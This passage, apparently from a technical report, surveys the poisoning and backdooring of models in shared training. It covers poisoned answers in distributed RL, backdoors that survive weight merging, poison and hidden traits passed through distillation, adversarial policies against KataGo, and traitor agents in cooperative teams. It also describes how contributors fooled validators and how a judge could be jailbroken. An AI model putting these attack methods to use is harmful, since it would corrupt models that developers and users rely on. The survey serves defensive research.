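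The second defence uses a separate language model to check each answer for errors, irrelevant material and malicious content. If this judge rejects an answer, the node sets the reward to 0. The defence can be used when nodes have different models, but a judge capable enough for the task has to check every incoming answer. The judge in the main tests had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models being trained.

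| Attack | Token-probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Worked until about update 50, then faded |
| Malicious code | Stopped | Stopped |
| Overlong answers | Not stopped | Not stopped |

False arithmetic probably passes the first check because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even for a model that nearly always writes "4".

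Overlong answers pass both checks. The model being trained wrote them, so their tokens are plausible, and their reasoning is relevant and correct. Some honest answers are also long. The only remedy Blagoev and colleagues found was a length limit for each type of task.

A softer option is to make length part of the reward. Jaghouar and colleagues subtracted 0.0003 for each token an answer was over or under a target length, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3. They did this to let users control how long the model reasons, so its value against an attacker is untested.

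The judge's reliability depended heavily on the model and its instructions. This table shows how often different judges accepted each kind of answer:

| Judge | False arithmetic | Inserted text | Honest, high-quality answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

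The 14-billion-parameter judge stopped 98.5% of false arithmetic and 96.2% of inserted text, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. A rejected answer gets a reward of 0, which counts as wrong, so the model learns to avoid it. The largest judge accepted far more of the inserted text, often because it didn't mention that the phrase was irrelevant. A group should therefore test its judge on the attacks it expects rather than assume that a larger model is safer.

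Even a few poisoned answers can matter if they get past the judge. If one does and the other 11 answers in its group score 0, its advantage is +3.3. This may be why false arithmetic still spread early in training.

Simpler defences did badly. A penalty for moving away from the original model barely slowed text insertion, and it made honest training worse. Models that judged incoming answers themselves learned to accept everything, because they received no reward for catching poisoned answers. Blagoev and colleagues also argue against filtering out answers with unusual rewards, the closest equivalent to robust aggregation, because a weak model needs its few unusually good answers to improve.

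None of the four attacks was adaptive. An attacker who knows about the judge could add text that persuades it to accept the answer, as in a jailbreak. Blagoev and colleagues left such attacks to future work, and there appears to be no published test of them. The stoppage rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

### How working networks check answers

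Open training networks have faced real cheats, who mostly want to be paid for doing less work. In *INTELLECT-2* and in grail, a network that pays contributors for answers, one central trainer updates the model and sends it back to everyone, so any poison that gets through reaches every copy.

Jaghouar and colleagues checked answers before training on them. They assigned questions using a formula based on the node's address, the training step and the number of answers already sent. This stopped contributors from picking easy questions, and would also make it harder to plant false arithmetic. The checks also covered the format of the data and whether each answer ended naturally. Contributors who failed lost money and their place in the network.

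The main check, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), was a proof that the contributor had used the right model. As a model processes text, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token. The contributor records the largest 128 of them at regular intervals, in a compressed form that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the correct model on the finished text and compares the numbers, allowing for small differences between computers. In the paper's tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms.

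But such a proof doesn't show that the model wrote the text, so a poisoned answer would pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a contributor can write anything, run the correct model over it afterwards, and submit a valid proof.

Contributors to grail exploited this gap. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, some wrote answers with a smaller model and used the correct model only for the proof. Others edited the first few tokens to reveal the solution, so the model no longer had to reason and its answers became much shorter. The second trick closely resembles the attacks of Blagoev and colleagues, because the edited text earned a full reward and taught the model a bad habit.

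Templar Research responded by checking how probable the tokens were, both across the whole answer and near its beginning. The 10th percentile of these probabilities was the most useful measure. It falls when many tokens are unlikely, but a single false digit would barely change it, so the check would probably miss false arithmetic.

The network also trains on answers before validators have finished checking them. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a bad answer can therefore affect training for one window of about six minutes, during which the trainer may make up to eight updates. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise learning, but that is weak evidence that the network is safe from poisoning, because poisoning can leave rewards almost unchanged. Fines and two-hour bans also matter less to an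 attacker who cares more about corrupting the model than about being paid.

Strict probability limits can cause problems on mixed hardware. Small rounding differences led to mismatches of roughly 30–75% when validators tried to reproduce hard cut-offs such as "the 50 most likely tokens", according to the notes to a later grail update, *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (erfanMhi, 2026). A separate check in the same update allowed for such differences by comparing the probabilities reported by the contributor with the validator's own. It produced no false alarms in 430,650 honest trials.

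A shared random seed would help validators detect much of the tampering that other checks miss. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, but a validator with the same model and seed can predict nearly every token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% matched, with rounding differences preventing exact agreement. Validators would immediately notice inserted text, but they might miss a single false digit because the method combines scores from many tokens to detect persistent cheating.

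The network has to assign the seed. If contributors could choose their own, an attacker could try 80 seeds and submit the longest answer, and every token would still match.

### Choosing checks for a shared training run

If all nodes have the same model, the group should assign questions and seeds, and finish checking answers before training on them. If the models differ, the group has to rely more on a judge. Both kinds of group need a length limit.

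The group can also extend the automatic checker to cover things an attacker might hide. For example, if Larkfield joined other companies to train a coding model, it could give a reward of 0 to any program that imports a library outside an approved list. This would block the malicious-code attack without a judge, as long as the approved libraries are safe.

To help detect attacks that nobody anticipated, Larkfield could train a second copy of the model on its own answers only. If the copy trained with the group used phrases or imports that the second copy didn't, or gave longer answers, Larkfield's staff would know where to look for poison.

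## Taking weights or training data from other models

Members of a shared training run can check each other's contributions before using them. A company that downloads a finished model, or trains on another model's answers, usually knows much less about what it is getting. An attacker may have corrupted the other model months earlier, and it may still pass every ordinary test.

Larkfield's chatbot takes weights from its base model and training data from its teacher. Suppose its developers also want to build in two extensions from a public website, one that improves its Spanish and one that handles complaints.

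### How a backdoor survives merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. The models normally have to descend from the same base, because otherwise the same position in two lists of weights can have unrelated functions. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on task i, the difference between them is a task vector:

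Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of the task vectors:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢΔᵢ

A contributor who plants a backdoor submits a task vector with two parts, Δⱼ = cⱼ + b. Honest training would have produced cⱼ, and b is the change that creates the backdoor. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, measure b by subtracting the weights of a clean model from those of a backdoored model trained for the same task. Putting both parts into the sum gives:

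θ_merged = θ_clean + λⱼb

Here θ_clean is the merged model that would have resulted if every contributor had been honest. Merging therefore keeps the whole backdoor but shrinks it, to a tenth of its original strength if ten models each have a weight of 0.1.

Whether a tenth is enough depends on the trigger. Suppose the trigger has to add at least 1 to the score of the attacker's chosen label. A white square that the base model ignores might add 5 in the backdoored model, but only 0.5 after merging with nine clean models, so the attack fails. The attacker can instead search for a pattern that already pushes the base model towards the chosen label. If that pattern adds 0.8 in each clean model and 5.8 in the backdoored one, it adds 1.3 after merging, so the attack succeeds.

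Such a pattern is an adversarial example against the base model, and the backdoor strengthens it. Pawlak and colleagues found that these patterns still worked even when every merged model was clean, so rejecting tampered contributions would not remove the whole threat.

The team merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned from CLIP for the same task:

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-100 | Success on ImageNet100 |
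|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern (BadNets) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed pattern, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Pattern optimised on the base (BadMerging) | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Optimised pattern, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

The team strengthened the attack by comparing the backdoored model with several clean ones and adding up only the weight changes that had the same sign in every comparison. Keeping a random selection of changes instead raised BadMerging's success to only 35.9% and 92.6%. In every case, accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.2 points of that of a clean merge.

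Earlier researchers had noticed that merging several backdoored models could cancel their backdoors. The first row of the table fits that observation, but the last row shows that a careful attacker can prevent this cancellation.

### Removing a backdoor after merging

Optimised triggers exploit the same weaknesses in the base model, so their backdoor vectors resemble each other. Pawlak and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders train a simple backdoor of their own and subtract its vector from the merged model. On ImageNet100, this lowered BadMerging's success rate from 84% to about 65%, but the strengthened attack's only from 99.99% to 99.8%.

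Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tested this defence and several others on CLIP models for six tasks. The attacker contributed the CIFAR-100 model and wanted the merged model to mislabel pictures of cars. The trigger worked 79.3% of the time on the separate car model, which the attacker could not access, and 98.4% of the time on the merged model, so merging made the attack more effective.

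Their own defence, LFPM, adds a repair model to the merge:

1. Use 10,000 ordinary images to learn an alteration that strongly changes the merged model's internal features but leaves the content of the picture recognisable. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model so that blends of it with the merged model classify both altered and unaltered images correctly.
3. Blend the repair model's task vector into the merged model.

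When two models share a base, averaging their weights produces a model whose internal features are close to the average of theirs. The method relies on this to let the defender estimate what a merged model will do without building it.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. LoBAM is an attack through LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Many public extensions are made this way. The adaptive attack is a version of BadMerging that Zhu and colleagues designed against LFPM.

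| Defence | Accuracy under BadMerging | BadMerging | Adaptive attack | LoBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 98.4% | 99.96% | 86.1% |
| Subtracting a known backdoor | 42.9% | 64.2% | 80.1% | 8.6% |
| SAU (adversarial training) | 47.0% | 63.0% | 99.2% | 7.3% |
| SAM (makes the model less sensitive to weight changes) | 40.6% | 10.0% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| PAM (a related method) | 46.7% | 4.4% | 18.1% | 3.1% |
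| LFPM | 58.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

LFPM lowers accuracy by about 5 points and is clearly the best of these defences against BadMerging. Against LoBAM, the two sensitivity methods do about as well as LFPM. The adaptive result would be more convincing if an outside team had designed the attack. Both papers tested only image classifiers based on CLIP, so Larkfield can't assume that LFPM would remove a backdoor from a merged chatbot.

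Robust aggregation rules from federated learning are poorly suited to model merging, because contributors to a merge usually train for different tasks. A rule that discards unusual task vectors might remove the only one from a model trained on Spanish.

### Poison that a student copies from its teacher

A learner can also inherit problems by training on another model's answers. The simplest case is a teacher model whose answers visibly contain the poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is one of the contractors writing the teacher's training examples and does not tamper with the student directly.

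In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the teacher, was trained on 10,000 examples, 25 of which were summaries of product reviews that also recommended an invented shop. The teacher then recommended the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries. A 2-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's answers did so in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned the shop in other tasks, so a general test would not have revealed the problem.

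In another test, the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. Much of this increase probably occurred because the advertisement appeared in roughly 70% of the 5,000 answers the teacher wrote for the student, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's own training examples. This would make the student far more likely to learn advertising as a general habit.

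The poison also passed between unrelated models. When a Qwen teacher trained a Gemma student, the advertisement appeared in 1.6% of the teacher's answers on unseen tasks and 46.8% of the student's. Results were similar for other kinds of poison; for example, a teacher that wrote password generators with predictable seeds 75.8% of the time produced a student that did so 88.5% of the time.

Common filters didn't catch the poisoned examples because the attacker had used two language models to write and revise them until the advertisement looked natural. One type of filter looks for text with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, but the poisoned examples had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones. A 32-billion-parameter model that rated examples for bias did not score the poisoned ones differently from the clean ones.

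Chaudhari and colleagues recommend rules for each task instead of a general search for bias. For example, a review summary shouldn't recommend alternative products. Larkfield could write such rules for its chatbot's main tasks, but each rule stops only the kind of harm its author thought of.

### Poison built to reach synthetic data

The attacker in those experiments had a significant advantage, because the poisoned examples used the same kinds of question that the student's developer would later put to the teacher. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning without this advantage. They poisoned 2% of the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had the model answer ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the poison.

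Almost none did; the team puts the share at under 0.1%, although its detailed results range from 0 to 1.1%. The share is low because ordinary questions rarely concern the poisoned topic. Among more than 4 million questions in public training sets, at most 0.24% in any set were relevant to the team's poison. Using more poison wouldn't help the attacker much, since the student's developer chooses the questions.

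The Virus Infection Attack avoids this obstacle by hiding the poison inside normal answers on other subjects. The attacker looks for short phrases that are common but have many different continuations, and inserts the poison after them. Each phrase gets a score:

log(times the phrase occurs) − log(times its most common continuation follows it)

A phrase that occurs 1,000 times with the same continuation every time scores 0. Another phrase that occurs 1,000 times, but whose most common continuation follows only 50 times, scores log 20, or about 3. The second phrase is a better place for the poison because the model is less certain about what comes next. The attacker can also have a language model write linking text around the insertion to make it read more smoothly.

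| Poison | Share of synthetic answers: ordinary attack | Virus Infection Attack | With linking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a politician | Up to 0.2% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| A false value for the constant e | Up to 1.1% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| Recommendation of one company | Up to 0.06% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

According to Liang and colleagues, models trained on these answers were then about as badly affected as the poisoned model itself.

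Linking text makes the poison harder to detect in the first model's training data. A detector that looked for sudden jumps in perplexity caught 87% of randomly placed insertions, 46% of those placed at chosen phrases, and 29% of those that also had linking text. It wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples in each case.

The student's developer has an easier task than that detector. Even at 14.5%, the same false statement would appear in about one in seven answers, mostly to questions unrelated to it. Larkfield could list the sentences and claims that recur across answers on different topics, and have someone read the list before training begins. An attacker could defeat a simple count by varying the wording, or avoid attention by accepting a lower rate.

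### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model through data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. Cloud's team prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the sequences. The student also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

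Reading the data doesn't help, because there is nothing in it to find. The explanation is in the weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + t, where t is the small change that gave it the trait, and the student starts at θ₀. Let J be the matrix that records how the network's outputs respond to small changes in each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by approximately Jt. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

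s = ηJᵀJt

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

tᵀs = η‖Jt‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the data. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, even when the only data passed between them are lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for a single small step.

The calculation also shows why the effect usually needs a shared base. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides t, and its first training step may point in any direction relative to t. Cloud and colleagues also found in experiments that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights.

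The proof doesn't show that a particular trait will appear in the student's behaviour. Egan and colleagues tested animal preferences with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight new kinds of data, including lists of minerals, lists of names and summaries of news stories. Some preferences passed to the student in all eight. With news summaries, however, a preference for whales passed almost 100% of the time, and a preference for giraffes not at all.

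The effect can also depend on the format of the test. Two other teams found that the trait disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the training data. Using data that contained written reasoning, Egan and colleagues found that the preference was weak on ordinary questions and stronger when the questions also asked for reasoning. A developer who tests a student in only one format could therefore miss an inherited trait.

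Some hidden effects can reach models that don't share a base, but they work differently. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and some of the models began to answer like people from the 19th century. This required no teacher because the names themselves indicate the period, though few readers would notice. Backdoors can also pass between models of different sizes if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

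### When the teacher grades the student's answers

Ordinary distillation trains a student model on answers generated by a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these. Developers like this method because it corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

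In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation passes on backdoors more effectively than training on the teacher's text, even though the student never reads anything the teacher wrote. They trained teachers to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain uncommon word, and included that word in a small share of the distillation prompts. When 0.5% of the prompts contained the word, the backdoor worked in 31.7–71.7% of attempts on the students, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, it worked in up to 89.2%.

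The next table compares methods for one pair, with the word in 2% of prompts. The last column shows how often the student misbehaved when the word was absent.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the teacher supplies | Success with trigger | Misbehaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Student | Probabilities | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Offline, same objective | Teacher | Probabilities | 53.3% | 16.7% |
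| Offline, standard objective | Teacher | Probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Text only | Teacher | Text | 56.7% | 6.7% |

Removing every harmful answer that the student wrote didn't stop the transfer, because the signal is in the probabilities. For each token v, Fu and colleagues compare the teacher's probability with the trigger and without it:

δ(v) = log(q_trigger(v) / q_clean(v))

At a point in an answer where a refusal is possible, the trigger might raise the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 60%, a δ of about 4.1. Training pushes the student towards tokens with an above-average δ when the trigger is present. The student can learn this even from an answer in which it refused. Replacing both sets of probabilities with their average made the student behave almost the same with and without the trigger.

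Their defence uses the same comparison. It replaces uncommon words in the prompt with synonyms, gets the teacher's probabilities for both versions, and uses the rewritten prompt's probabilities wherever they differ noticeably from the original's. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. ONION, an older defence, cut it to 30.8%, and further training on clean data cut it only to 55.0%. The new defence assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word, so an attacker could probably avoid it by using a topic, a style or a combination of common words as the trigger.

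Each teacher and its student came from the same model family. Some pairs differed greatly in size, such as 32 and 8 billion parameters, so the two models couldn't have started from identical weights. Whether the attack works between families is an open question.

### When clean data weakens or strengthens poison

In one experiment on subliminal learning, taking 25% of the data from a clean teacher nearly stopped the transfer. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, reported that mixing in clean data can also make poison more harmful, contrary to what developers often assume.

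An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, told to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. The same Qwen model also wrote 100,000 lists for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on both sets answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

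Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. When a model was trained on 600 old bird names addressed to Michael, at most 10% of its answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names addressed to other users raised this to 71.9%. In a test with training examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the system prompt that had accompanied the cheating.

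Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large weights. In a simplified version, the student's use of German has two possible causes, the task of writing numbers and the name Michael. The poisoned lists always contain both, so the student can't learn their effects separately. Ridge regression divides the effect between them in proportion to the square of each one's prominence. If the task is three times as prominent as the name, it gets nine tenths of the effect. A question about the weather that mentions Michael therefore produces only a tenth of the effect.

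The clean lists contain the task but no German, so they push the task's share towards zero. The name then gets a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the number of poisoned lists and λ is the strength of the preference for small weights. This weight approaches 1 as n grows but is small when n is well below λ, which fits the finding that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

If the poisoned lists don't mention Michael, nothing distinguishes them from clean ones, and the student can only average the two. Clean data then weakens the poison, and in the German experiment, removing the name from the poisoned lists eliminated the backdoor. This may reconcile the two findings, because an ordinary subliminal preference has no trigger. But averaging alone would predict a smaller reduction from 25% clean data, so it is only part of the explanation. The rule also has exceptions. In one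 run, a Gemma model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones answered in German 74.0% of the time.

Clean examples of the same task in the same format strengthened the backdoor most, while clean but unrelated instruction data weakened it.

Liang and colleagues' low figures instead measure how much poison gets into the student's data, which depends on the questions the teacher receives. Poison about one politician rarely appears in answers to general questions, but poison in review summaries will appear often if the student's developer asks for review summaries. A buyer therefore has to check both whether the poison can reach the data and whether some feature of the prompts marks it.

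### Accepting a model or dataset

Before Larkfield uses another model's weights or answers, it should record where they came from: the base model and version, every teacher model, every merged extension, and who supplied the questions. This record shows which of the routes above an attacker could use, but not whether any of the earlier models or extensions is poisoned. The near-identical errors that Kim and colleagues found in two companies' models suggest that the record may also be incomplete.

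The teacher and student should have different base models when there is a choice. Larkfield's chatbot meets this condition if its two suppliers have described their models accurately, so subliminal transfer is unlikely. Poison that is visible in the training data can still pass between unrelated models. This precaution is not possible when merging models, because merging requires a common base model.

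Using several independent sources gives more protection. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate teacher on each source's data and combine the teachers' predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, the simplest version takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. If one teacher gives "Eagle" 90% and "The" 10%, while another gives them 0% and 95%, the lowest values are 0% and 10%, so the combined model writes "The". A new student then trains on the combined model's answers. The method comes close to applying robust aggregation to text.

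In one test, two teachers taught the student to end its answers with a joke, but each had a hidden preference for a different animal. With a variant of the method that falls back on the base model when the teachers disagree, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke and showed only 0.55 percentage points of extra preference for the two animals. In another test, up to three of the four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice. The student gave such advice in 2.5–5.0% of its answers to medical questions and kept the useful skill that all four teachers had learned.

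If every teacher must agree, one that lacks a useful skill can block it. When only three of four teachers taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under this strict rule. Requiring agreement from only three teachers restored it in 104, but also allowed bad medical advice in 36 of 80 answers when three teachers shared it. The method also fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers, and Narang and colleagues haven't tested it against teachers that adapt to the rule.

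The next step is to test the finished model for triggers, as well as a model trained on the new data, because Clarke and colleagues' results show that poisoned data can look harmless on its own. Larkfield should list whatever distinguishes each supplier's examples, such as names, system prompts or formatting, and put these features into unrelated questions. Inexact guesses can help, since a prompt that only resembled the trigger produced part of the misbehaviour in the cheating experiment. Replacing uncommon words with synonyms and comparing the answers can reveal other triggers. These tests won't find a trigger that nobody thinks to try, and an optimised trigger for a merged model may not look like a word or feature.

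Finally, Larkfield can compare the weight changes that different datasets from the same teacher produce. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's hidden trait affects every dataset about equally, while the skills in the datasets vary. It fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset, then searches for a direction in the weights along which the average change is large and varies little between datasets.

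Suppose three datasets change the trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and a skill by 2, 6 and 10. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, and the trait now stands out. (The full method uses a matrix of variances and covariances, S, and calculates S⁻¹ times the average update.)

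The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model does. In Egan and colleagues' tests, models mentioned the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the researchers could identify the trait without knowing it in advance. Subtracting the direction removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks.

STIFLE needs several varied datasets from one teacher, and the researchers used nine at a time. They tested only LoRA fine-tuning on one base model. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to judge the result. The team hasn't tried it on backdoors, which may not affect every dataset in the same way. For example, if only the review summaries in a supplier's data are poisoned, STIFLE could treat the poison as just another skill.

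## Protecting learners that act in the same environment

A learner with clean weights and training data can still face a hostile learner once it is running. If the two share an environment, the attacker can change what the victim observes just by acting in it, without editing the victim's inputs or sending it a message. For example, a driver can change another car's camera image by swerving, and a trader's orders appear in a rival's data feed.

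### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions. An adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains to make a particular victim fail, using only actions open to any participant. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained theirs in four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the victim, so that it no longer learns.
2. Let the attacker play many games against it.
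3. Reward the attacker when it wins, and penalise it when it loses or draws.
4. Update the attacker by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

Suppose T(s, a, v) determines the next state from the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v. Once the rule that picks v is fixed, the victim is just part of how the environment responds to a, so the attacker can learn its attack with ordinary reinforcement learning, without ever seeing the victim's weights. Developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after validating it, which gives an attacker the fixed victim this method needs.

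The victims were simulated robots that had learned several contests through self-play, meaning games against earlier versions of their opponents. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of games, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The team then hid the blocker's position from the runner:

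| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner can't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The normal blocker did better when the runner couldn't see it, and a blocker that was simply better at blocking should have too. The adversarial blocker depended on being seen, so it must have won by confusing the runner. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

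Training the runner further against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first, by tripping the runner. They saw this as some progress because the runner no longer fell over without being touched.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

These robots were not especially skilled, so their blind spots might have come from limited ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go and far better than any human. Their attackers could also query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position.

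The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so a second attacker was trained against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

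This attacker beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but most amateurs can beat the attacker, so it can't be winning through general skill. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

The attack transfers, at least in part, between Go programs trained in a similar way. The unchanged attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without any help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the trick against several more programs.

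### How hardened Go programs fared

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the resulting networks and tried two more defences of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program then learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the problem. New attackers beat all three:

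| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, plus positions from both attacks above (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
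| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The attacker in the second row won 27% when the defender searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked. But extra search takes time on every move, and the attacks still took far less computation than KataGo's training. The gift attack took 6% as much, and the separately trained ring attack took less than 5%.

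Each defended program learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time, without learning a general defence. The new rings differed in size, in position and in the stones inside them. People barely notice such differences, and a novice can learn to defend against all the variants. In the alternating training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so the program trained against only a few variants.

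Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays its equal has little reason to explore strange positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent test of this idea in a different two-player game. An attacker was trained against each finished policy, which was kept frozen. Policies from two population methods, League and PSRO, were harder to exploit than one that had trained without an opponent. This is encouraging but doesn't settle whether varied opponents would fix the weakness in KataGo, which did train against an opponent and still had it.

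### When a team member is compromised

In a cooperative team, all members share one reward, and each learns to rely on the others. A single compromised member can therefore harm the team far more than the loss of its own work would. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) manipulated what one member of a team in the video game StarCraft II observed, so that it chose harmful actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to zero.

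*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a compromised agent whose behaviour misled its teammates into losing. The agent hid behind them while they attacked as usual. Once they were all dead, it walked forward and was quickly killed too.

Teams can train for this, but there is a trade-off. Suppose a warehouse robot can lift a large box with a partner or carry small boxes alone, with these rewards:

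| Robot's choice | Partner helps | Partner lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a large box together | 10 | −10 |
| Carry small boxes alone | 4 | 4 |

One partner in ten is a traitor that always lets go, and the robot keeps the same partner for ten rounds. Its total reward depends on its strategy:

| Strategy | Honest partner | Traitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lift together | 100 | −100 | 80 |
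| Always work alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lift together until the partner lets go, then work alone | 100 | 26 | 92.6 |

Working alone has the best worst case but gives up the help of honest partners. The last strategy has the best average because the robot learns what kind of partner it has, but it is weaker when the stakes vary. If the tenth box were worth ten times as much, a traitor could help with the first nine boxes and then drop the tenth, for a total of −10.

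Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained teams to adapt in this way. During training, any member could be controlled by a separate learner that looked for the most damaging actions. The other members weren't told which one it was, so each learned to estimate this from its observations so far and to act on the estimate.

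The researchers then froze the trained policies and trained new attackers to control each member in turn. In StarCraft and two simpler games, the defended teams came close to the highest reward possible under attack, and did about as well as teams that were told who the traitor was. When nobody attacked, they cooperated about as well as ordinary teams. Each game had at most one traitor, so it remains unclear how well the defence would work against two traitors working together.

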